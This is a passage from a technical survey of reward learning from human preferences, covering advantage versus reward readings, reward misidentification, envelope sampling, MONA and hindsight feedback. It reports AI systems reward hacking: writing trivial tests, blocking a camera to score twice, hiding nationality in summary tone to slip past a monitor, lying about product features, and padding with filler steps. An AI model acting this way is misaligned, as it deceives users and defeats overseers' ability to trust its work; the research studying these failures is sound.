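They nevertheless advise against the shift in practice. A designer who is confident that the raters chose by regret can act greedily on the original scores without it. If the raters chose by partial return, the shift can change which behavior is optimal. In the corridor, the network would then have learned the true reward of −1 for every move. Subtracting the best score in each cell leaves zero everywhere, so bumping into the wall forever becomes as good as reaching the goal. Finding the highest score in each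 state can also be hard when there are many possible actions.

Their preferred repair works under either assumption about the raters. It includes some segments that run past the end of the episode, as in the second batch of delivery comparisons, and scores every step in the absorbing state as zero. These segments contain fewer ordinary steps than others of the same length, so the offset no longer cancels.

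Two two-step segments in the corridor show how this determines c. In one, the agent starts in cell 2, steps to the goal and spends the second step in the absorbing state. In the other, it starts in cell 1 and walks to the goal in two steps. Neither contains a mistake, so regret raters choose each half the time. A network with an offset of c scores the segments c and 2c, so it predicts an even split only if c = 0. With c = 1.5, it would predict that raters choose the longer walk 82% of the time.

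If raters choose by partial return, the segments are worth −1 and −2, so raters choose the shorter walk 73% of the time. The true reward of −1 per step fits this result, but a reward of +1 per step doesn't. The same comparisons therefore anchor the scores correctly whether the network learns an advantage or a reward.

Knox and colleagues measured the effect in 30 larger gridworlds with three-step segments. Adding segments with early endings moved the best scores closer to zero at every dataset size. The shift was larger with more comparisons, but the scores didn't reach zero. According to the paper's main text and appendix, agents trained on the scores did poorly without these segments, while greedy agents were not noticeably affected. One figure caption reverses these results, probably by mistake, because a constant offset can't change a greedy agent's choices.

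Early endings also help when raters actually choose by partial return. In earlier simulations on 100 gridworlds, Knox and colleagues had simulated raters choose that way and fitted a reward on the same assumption. The resulting policies were worse without early endings, but rewards recovered through the regret model were not sensitive to early endings in this way.

Anchoring the absorbing state relies on people valuing the time after an episode at zero. Knox and colleagues doubt that they always do. Someone watching a delivery robot may be glad it finished early because it can now start another job. The method also can't be used when every segment is a single step, such as a whole chatbot reply, because a one-step segment can't continue past the end of an episode.

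Anchoring also removes only the constant part of the error, so a network may still score particular states too high or too low. Knox and colleagues conclude that even with these segments, training often introduces an arbitrary bias toward or against ending the episode.

### The same bias in imitation learning

Researchers had already found this bias in methods that learn from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that a move came from an expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns a reward for moves that look like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that the formula for turning D into a reward can matter as much as what the classifier has learned.

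One common formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so it rewards the agent for every step it survives. Another, log D, is always negative, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but early in training the classifier easily identifies the agent's unskilled actions, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early.

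Their example has the same layout as the corridor, with two states and a goal. The expert walks straight to the goal. The agent goes right, back, right again and then to the goal. Moving right from the first state makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D = 1/2. The final step makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. Going back earns about zero, because the expert never does it.

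Under the always-positive formula with γ = 0.99, the detour raises the agent's score unless the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for the last step. The ratio is about 63%, so the agent scores higher than the expert by repeating part of the route.

In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained with this constant reward reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than an agent that directly copied the demonstrations. Staying upright keeps the episode going, so the agent earned more reward by not falling. Good performance on such a task is therefore poor evidence that the learned reward is good.

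The same formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. The arm learned these tasks once the classifier also scored the absorbing state, because the agent's choice then depended on the difference between the learned rewards for an ordinary step and for the absorbing state, which can have either sign. Fixing the absorbing state's reward at zero, as Knox and colleagues do, would not have helped, because an always-positive formula would still make every ordinary step better than being finished.

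### Wrong scores on behavior that raters rarely saw

Anchoring can't correct the score of a move that rarely appears in the comparisons. Suppose all scores in the corridor equal A*, except that bumping the wall gets +0.2 instead of −1. If the agents that produced the data bumped the wall in only one step in a thousand, the mean squared error is only 0.00144. But an agent trained on these scores bumps the wall forever, so a move that was rare in the data becomes the only one it makes.

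*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behavior when an agent optimizes it. One cause is a feature correlated with what raters want in the recorded behavior that is not what they want. The reward model can use this feature to predict raters' choices on familiar behavior, and the agent can then produce the feature without doing what raters want.

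Loops make the damage worse, but a single decision is enough for it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a language model that gives one reply and is then finished. A surrogate, such as a reward model or an AI judge, scores the replies in place of people. Training maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the idealized solution, the new probability of each reply y is

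π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(β · score(y))

where a larger β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimization.

In the simplest case, good replies have a true score of 0 and bad ones −1, but the surrogate gives bad replies a positive score. Suppose that score is +1 and the original model gives a bad reply 1% of the time. The surrogate is then exactly right on 99% of replies, and its mean squared error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. After training, the model gives a bad reply 36% of the time with β = 4 and 97% of the time with β = 8.

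A bound in Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, shows what determines the size of this failure. Let E be the reward model's mean squared error on its training data. The gap between a policy's expected learned score and its expected true score is at most

C · √E

The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved from the training data. It is the root mean square, over the data, of each reply's probability under the new policy divided by its probability in the data. C equals 1 if these probabilities match for every reply, and it grows quickly if the policy favors replies that were rare in the data.

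In the example with β = 8, bad replies are about 97 times as common under the new policy as in the data, so C is about 9.7. Since √E = 0.2, the bound is 1.94. The actual gap is also 1.94, because 97% of the new policy's replies are scored 2 too high. Low training error therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap by itself, since optimization can increase C while E stays the same.

Removing this dependence would require further assumptions about the errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers every reward function whose average absolute difference from the learned one on the data is at most ε. For any policy, the worst of these functions lowers the policy's score by ε times a similar coverage coefficient, so a designer who knows only the average error can't rule out a loss of that size.

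Dandapanthula and colleagues bound how much worse the trained model is than one trained on the true scores. Their bound is also a product of coverage and error, but it uses the variance of the error. Variance ignores constant offsets, which is correct here because the model makes only one decision, and adding the same constant to every option's score doesn't change which option is best. Offsets matter again when developers add up scores for the separate steps of a model's reasoning.

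### Finding the errors before or during training

The usual defense is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's behavior, retrain the reward model and repeat. This brings the data closer to what the policy does, but each round requires more human work and another training run. Three recent methods try to find the harmful errors with less effort.

Dandapanthula and colleagues use a method called envelope sampling to choose which replies people label. It starts from the replies that a model trained on the uncorrected surrogate would give, because the surrogate overrates those replies. A random sample of the original model's replies would contain mostly ordinary ones, which the surrogate already scores correctly. Envelope sampling then accepts unlikely replies more often than likely ones, so that the labels cover many different errors instead of only the few most common. The developer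 corrects the surrogate with these labels before the real training starts.

The paper proves that this choice minimizes the worst-case coverage factor in its bound, provided that the true and corrected scores are both close to the surrogate's. It acknowledges that a developer usually can't check this condition.

In one test, a language model had to choose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer the user had already stated, and an AI judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% after training on the judge's scores. The error rate stayed above 33% with 256 labels drawn from the model's ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling.

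The experiment used a deliberately flawed judge and corrected it by replacing its score with the true one for each labeled answer. It therefore measures how fast a method finds errors, but not how well a correction carries over to new questions. Envelope sampling needed about 450 draws to find all 116 answers, while ordinary sampling needed more than 14,000.

In a second, more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs, including ones the model had made up. Another AI model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes.

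| Clinical-note model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The correction prevented most of the harm, but the trained model was barely better than the untrained one. A stronger AI model, not a physician, supplied the labels and the quality scores.

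Errors can also be found during training, as the policy begins to exploit them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads 32 sampled replies and their scores every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes at most one new penalty each time. A second model checks every reply against the active penalties and subtracts 0.5 for each one that applies. A penalty is dropped when the policy no longer triggers it.

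They trained models for counseling and for creative writing, with and without the penalties, and measured quality on separate benchmarks. "End" is the average over the last quarter of training.

| Task | Reward model only, best checkpoint | Reward model only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

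Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark results fell. By the end, about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit does much harm in one reply, which helps explain why comparing individual replies might not discourage it. Retraining the reward model on the penalized habits did not prevent further exploitation.

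Stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have captured much of the benefit of the penalties. In counseling, the penalties gained 0.45 over the end of ordinary training but only 0.15 over its best checkpoint. But finding that checkpoint requires an independent measure of quality, because the reward score keeps rising even as quality falls.

Both methods were tested on written replies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses longer tasks in which a person has written an imperfect reward function. In a traffic simulation, for example, the reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The trained agent raises it by having self-driving cars block an on-ramp, so that no one can merge and slow down the highway.

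Their method trains an agent on the written reward and collects comparisons between its episodes and those of a reference policy, which need not be good. When the written reward ranks a pair incorrectly, the method mainly lowers the scores in the rejected episode and leaves the preferred one alone. It then retrains the agent and repeats the process. Raising scores can turn a loop with a negative total score into one with a positive total, but lowering them can't.

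The researchers tested this on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gridworld, with three random seeds each. After two rounds of correction, it did better than every alternative in three of the four tasks and tied with the best in traffic control. By the end, it matched or beat all alternatives in every task. The raters were simulated and compared whole episodes by total reward.

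They also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that raters always choose the episode with less regret and that the comparisons cover everything the two policies might do. The guarantee doesn't cover further optimization that changes the policy again. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

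## When is it right to optimize only the next step?

The loops and early stopping caused by a badly learned advantage appear when an agent adds up scores over time. Standard preference tuning of chat models avoids them because it scores each reply on its own, without adding scores across turns or considering what the user writes next. Each reply is therefore a single-step task, or bandit problem, with a discount factor of γ = 0 between turns.

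Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, optimized only the next step, although both systems hold long conversations. They call this "an unexplained decision". A reply can change what the user says next and how useful the following reply can be, but training with γ = 0 ignores these effects unless the score already includes them.

### One set of scores, two readings

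Suppose a user says that a program keeps crashing and asks for a fix. The assistant can guess at the cause or ask for the error message. Guessing earns a reward of 4, and the user then leaves. Asking earns only 1, because answering takes the user effort, but the user then pastes the message and the assistant can give the right fix, which earns 6. Future rewards are not discounted.

| First reply | Reward | Q* | A* |
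|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at the cause | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Ask for the error message | 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0 |

Raters who judge by reward choose the guess 95% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the guess 3 points above the question, and training at γ = 0 produces an assistant that guesses. If raters judge by regret instead, they choose the question 95% of the time, and the same training produces an assistant that asks.

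Suppose a developer has only the fitted model, which scores the guess 4 and the question 1. If the scores are advantages plus a constant for each prompt, they are enough to show that the guess is the better reply. If they are rewards, the developer must also count the reward of 6 that follows the question, so the question is better, with a total of 7 to the guess's 4. The developer can tell which reading is correct only from how the raters judged the replies.

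Knox and colleagues propose that the reward models used to train chat models learn the optimal advantage function, A*, rather than reward. If so, the usual training procedure is correct to set γ = 0, because the optimal policy is the same for any γ when A* serves as the reward. If the models learn reward instead, the same procedure is short-sighted, and its success is harder to explain.

We can't infer γ from comparisons of single replies if raters judge by reward, because γ never discounts the first reward. In the example, asking is the better reply when 1 + 6γ is more than 4, so when γ is above 0.5, but reward raters prefer the guess 95% of the time whatever γ is. Regret raters' choices would depend on γ. At γ = 0.25, asking is worth 2.5, so they would choose the guess 82% of the time, and at γ = 1 they would choose it 5% of the time.

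A developer who favors the reward reading can't solve the problem just by raising γ, because comparisons within one prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. If the reward model happens to score every reply to the pasted error message 5 points lower, the right fix gets 1 instead of 6, the total for asking falls to 2, and the guess again scores higher. Adding scores across turns requires data that link turns, such as comparisons of whole conversations.

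The case for the advantage reading is mostly indirect. Raters in the delivery game knew its rules, but a person comparing two chatbot replies has to imagine how the conversation would continue. The reading also depends on the rater expecting a good continuation. If the assistant in the example botched the second reply and earned 2 instead of 6, asking would be worth 3 and guessing would be the better choice.

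### Turns and tokens

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each turn therefore contains a second sequence of steps, and γ = 0 does not apply between them. According to Knox and colleagues, the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave every token a reward of zero except the last, which received the reward model's score for the whole reply. With γ = 0 between tokens, the score would affect only how the model learns to choose the last token, and the model would learn nothing about how to begin a reply.

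The user doesn't respond between tokens, so Knox and colleagues treat the whole reply as one action and the token sequence as a way of choosing it. Building the reply in small steps makes the choice manageable, because there are too many possible replies to score each one. The training code is the same whether the number at the end of the reply is a reward or an advantage. A developer can therefore optimize over hundreds of tokens while considering only the next turn.

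### An older argument for short horizons

Researchers who trained agents with live human feedback had settled on short horizons years earlier. In these experiments, a person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) noticed that every earlier project had discounted the future heavily. Most used a discount factor between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone's own system, TAMER, used zero. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value.

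Knox and Stone first point out that people praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive reward than negative. Eight of the Tetris trainers did so even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game. The extra praise acts like a positive constant added to A*, so an agent can accumulate reward by looping endlessly instead of finishing the task. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. Even at γ = 0.99, a loop with a reward of 0.5 per step has a return of 50, which may be more than a trainer can give for finishing.

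The first test of the idea used recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained the car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst performance the task allowed, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents earned more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. But the trainers may have adapted to the agents they were training, which used γ = 0.

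In a second experiment, 42 people each trained a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 cells, with the discount factor set from the start to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success became rarer as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not, but those groups had only ten and eight people. In 35 of the 42 learned reward models, at least one loop had a positive total reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key.

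The follow-up article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), kept the long horizon and changed the task. Reaching the goal now sent the agent back to the start, and the agent treated this as an ordinary move, so reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. Agents then performed well at every discount factor tested below 1. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first success with long-horizon learning from human reward. They also found evidence that a long horizon helps an agent learn where the goal is rather than one fixed route to it, which is useful if that route is later blocked. However, the surplus of praise still caused trouble in the continuing task when the algorithm mainly updated its estimates for states near the agent's current position, as many common algorithms do.

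In these experiments, γ = 0 helps because it makes the agent ignore a harmful offset in the feedback. The experiments don't show that the feedback was an advantage. Still, the 2012 paper suggests that if γ = 0 proves ideal in general, researchers may need a word other than "reward" for what trainers provide.

### Planning through an overseer's approval

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends a short horizon as a safety measure against multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent gets a high return from an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. The overseer (whoever or whatever supplies the reward) may not recognize such a strategy, so a method that relies on noticing and penalizing it could fail.

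A MONA agent chooses the action that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards are absent from the objective. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why those steps are useful.

If the approval equals the expected V* of the next state and there is no discounting, the immediate reward plus the approval equals Q*, so choosing the action with the highest sum is optimal. If the approval comes from an ordinary expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert, for the same reason that one round of policy iteration never makes a policy worse. MONA therefore requires overseers to judge each action in a way that accounts for the future, as regret raters already do without being asked.

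The safety argument rests on a theorem about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something the training objective counts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects all later states, those states affect later rewards, and the objective counts every one of those rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, the objective for an action counts only that step's immediate reward and approval. No path runs through a later state or reward to either of these, so the agent has control incentives only over the immediate state and its two reward terms.

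The theorem doesn't guarantee good behavior. An agent can still arrive at a hack by chance if the first move scores well for other reasons. The agent also has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a rater believe an action will turn out well.

### Tests, cameras and imperfect foresight

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on short programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests for the program it would write next. A second copy of the model, with fixed weights, judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote the program and earned a score between 0 and 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the programming reward. Both training methods used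 these rewards, but only ordinary training counted the programming reward toward the test-writing step.

Suppose varied tests and trivial tests are equally correct and earn 0.1 each, and the model's program passes 70% of the varied tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the reward for the tests, so it favors trivial tests (0.1 + 1) over varied ones (0.1 + 0.7). MONA counts only the 0.1 that both earn, so it gives the model no reason to write tests with better coverage or to abandon any varied tests it already writes.

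Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached the higher measured reward, while MONA produced programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model would answer a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitting a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

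The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. The designers wanted exactly one box in the hole, so the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push both in and earn the reward twice. The approval came from the value function of a policy that was optimal for the intended task.

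An agent that looked one step ahead and used this approval pushed in one box, as intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents with neural-network policies.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
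| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also corrected an agent that began by blocking the camera every time. Since that agent could already carry out the hack, this is good evidence that the change in incentives matters.

To imitate an overseer with poor foresight, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval. One-step agents then failed at the task more often. Looking several steps ahead restored their performance, and even with a lot of noise, agents could do well at some horizon without blocking the camera. When the horizon was too long, they blocked it again. Agents given no approval at all also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided the hack better than agents given very noisy approval. How far ahead agents could safely look depended partly on how hard the hack was. They could look further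 in a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes. A designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't use its difficulty to choose a horizon.

Noise is also a mild kind of error, because it makes the overseer's estimates unreliable without pushing them toward the hack. In this experiment, the overseer's underlying values were exactly right.

### What a short horizon costs

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming task, the model could read its tests and write a program that only lists the expected answers. A chatbot could also flatter a user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, but they acknowledge that this limit may be tight for very capable systems. They define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a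 turn of dialogue or a single web request is a natural choice of step.

MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward is flawed, the overseer may not be able to tell whether an incomprehensible move with a high return is brilliant or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA's drawbacks outweighed its benefits for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still usually detect and correct.

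### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer with poor foresight could try an action and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a third task, where a model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. In the data they built, nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4 points.

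Ordinary training exceeded that limit without alerting the monitor. The model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then use that tone to decide. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgment of the summary with a measured outcome. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval. Multi-step hacking returned, even though the agent still optimized one step at a time. It learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone because this led the frozen copy to make decisions that earned more reward.

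In the terms used for advantages, this approval accurately estimated an action's value under the frozen policy, but for the wrong reward. MONA depends on an overseer who predicts whether a plan serves the intended goal, and basing approval on a measured outcome brings in every flaw in the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank approval methods by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In the method Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right most often, the overseer judges how useful the action looks, given that the agent will carry on. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer watches the full episode and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

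### Evaluators whom the model can mislead

Overseers who rely on prediction also have a weakness, because the reply they are judging may shape what they predict. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a shopping assistant. The customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can learn about the products only from the assistant. If the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation by lying.

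The true utility of a purchase, measured separately, was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. When a model was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, because the model had learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

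Hindsight simulation instead shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a judgment. A language model playing the customer makes a purchase, learns whether the product has the feature, and then compares two conversations. The simulation may contain mistakes, but what the assistant tells the customer doesn't affect them, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

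Language models supplied all the training feedback, but 200 people took part in the final test. Each person shopped with one of the two assistants, rated the service, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
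| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyer sends the product back) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most worrying for ordinary preference tuning. Customers were about equally happy with both assistants until they saw the results, so a developer could not have used immediate ratings to identify which one was deceiving customers. This also limits the interpretation of chat-model training in terms of advantage. A score can include the rater's forecast of the future, but if that forecast is wrong, training at γ = 0 optimizes the mistaken forecast.

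Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight feedback is approval based on outcomes, and cite their loan result as an example of how it fails. They would rather keep foresight and use other methods against deception within a single step. The two experiments are compatible because each favors a different source of information. In the shop, the simulated outcome reflects what the customer really wanted, while the forecast depends on the seller's word. In the loan task, the outcome measure is biased and the overseer's rule against using nationality is sound. Hindsight should help when results are easier to judge than promises, and do harm when an agent can make bad results look good.

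Real overseers will also often be learned models, and there is little evidence yet on how MONA works with them. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with two classifiers trained on recorded behavior. Approval was the estimated probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior minus the estimated probability that it belonged to the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most used a single random seed. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect weak training more than safe approval. With longer training, the agent could learn either the intended task or the hack.

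## What happens when step scores are added up in language-model training?

Preference tuning gives each chatbot reply a single score, so there are no step scores to add up. Developers who train models on long math or programming problems often want more detailed scores, because a solution may contain ten good steps and one mistake that makes the answer wrong. A process reward model scores every step of the model's reasoning, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution.

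Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write out the training objectives for outcome scores and process scores in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The return is a single number given at the end of the solution when training uses outcome scores, and a sum with one term per step when it uses process scores. Because the model's output determines the number of steps, episodes vary in length, and adding a constant to every score can change which behavior is best.

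### A score that already looks ahead

In these tasks, the state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. Transitions are deterministic because writing a step only appends it to the text. The true reward is a success reward for a correct final answer.

People can label each step as correct or incorrect, but this is expensive, so developers often have a language model finish the partial solution several times, then check the answers. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled eight completions after each step and labeled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. They trained the process reward model to predict these labels.

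Suppose the completing model succeeds 25% of the time from some point in a solution. At least one of eight attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, so Gao and colleagues' process reward model, if well trained, outputs about 0.9. Other projects use the average success rate, which would be 0.25 here. Both scores estimate the chance of eventual success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average success rate is the completing policy's action value, Q. Gao and colleagues' score is the action value of a policy that gets eight attempts.

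Such a score is useful for choosing between solutions. But adding it up over the steps of one solution causes the same problem as using Q* as the reward in the corridor, because every score already includes the expected final success. Scores based on human labels of correctness aren't values in this sense, but their sum also grows with the number of steps if each acceptable step gets a positive score.

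### Points for filler

In an early demonstration, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of difficult math problems. Training on the success reward alone raised accuracy from 24.90% to 30.58%. When they added the process reward model's scores to the success reward, accuracy fell to 11.16% after the first pass through the training data, less than half the starting accuracy.

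The model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". These steps scored between 0.96 and 0.98. It then produced single words and emoji, some of which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return for this response was 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

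In the experiment, a correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned its score, so six filler steps scored at 0.9 earned more than a correct answer. Even at 0.12 per step, 42 filler steps were enough to exceed 5 points.

Each step makes the text longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, and the test for loops with a positive total score doesn't literally apply. But a filler step barely changes the chance of success, so it works like a loop that the model can repeat until it reaches the length limit.

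Gao and colleagues partly blame the process reward model for failing to recognize meaningless repetition as poor. A more accurate model would reduce the points for emoji, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because 0.9 is the correct score for a filler step that leaves the chance of success at 90%.

The researchers tested this explanation by padding finished solutions with nonsense steps at the end, a repeated step from the middle, or a repeat of the last sentence. With summed scores, the first two kinds of padding produced much higher returns than the original solution. A length penalty didn't reliably prevent this. Averaging the step scores failed when the last sentence was repeated, because repeating any sentence that scores above the solution's average raises the average.

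### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step k = min(score_k − η, 0)

Most acceptable steps then earn nothing, and only steps below the threshold lose points. As with A*, no step can earn a positive reward. But Clip uses the same threshold everywhere, so on a hard problem even the best available step may be penalized. Twelve steps that each fall 0.5 below the threshold lose 6 points in total, more than the 5 points for a correct answer, so a model could get a higher total reward by stopping after one such step.

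The second repair, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with K steps,

reward for step k = score_k − score_(k+1), for k below K − 1

The next-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets zero because the success reward already covers it. Adding these rewards from step k onward cancels everything except the first term:

return from step k = score_k + success reward

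The table applies these rules to a four-step solution with scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and to a padded copy with ten filler steps, each scoring 0.9, added before the last step. It leaves out the success reward, which is the same for both. For potential-based shaping, the bare problem scores 0.5 and the potential at the end is zero.

| Rule | Original, 4 steps | Padded, 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
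| Sum of scores | 3.2 | 12.2 |
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Potential-based shaping | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Delta looks like potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, since shaping gives the new score minus the old one. To show why the difference matters, the next table follows a solution that goes wrong at step 3. The bare problem again has a score of 0.5.

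| Step | Score | Delta reward | Return from here, Delta | Shaping reward | Return from here, shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 (mistake) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 (answer) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The algorithm sets how much to encourage a step from the return starting at that step. Under Delta, this return contains the step's own score and no later ones, so a step isn't encouraged for being followed by a mistake, even though step 2 earns the largest individual reward because a mistake follows it. Under shaping, the return is the negative of the score *before* the step. It is the same whatever the model writes next, so shaping can't encourage one choice of step over another.

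The learner under Delta therefore treats the score as a one-step advantage. It looks ahead to the final answer for the success reward but only one step for the process score. The algorithm also estimates the expected return given the current prefix (the problem and the steps so far) and subtracts it. This removes the part of the score that depends only on the prefix and leaves a measure of how much better this step is than the alternatives. A filler step that leaves the chance of success unchanged gains little.

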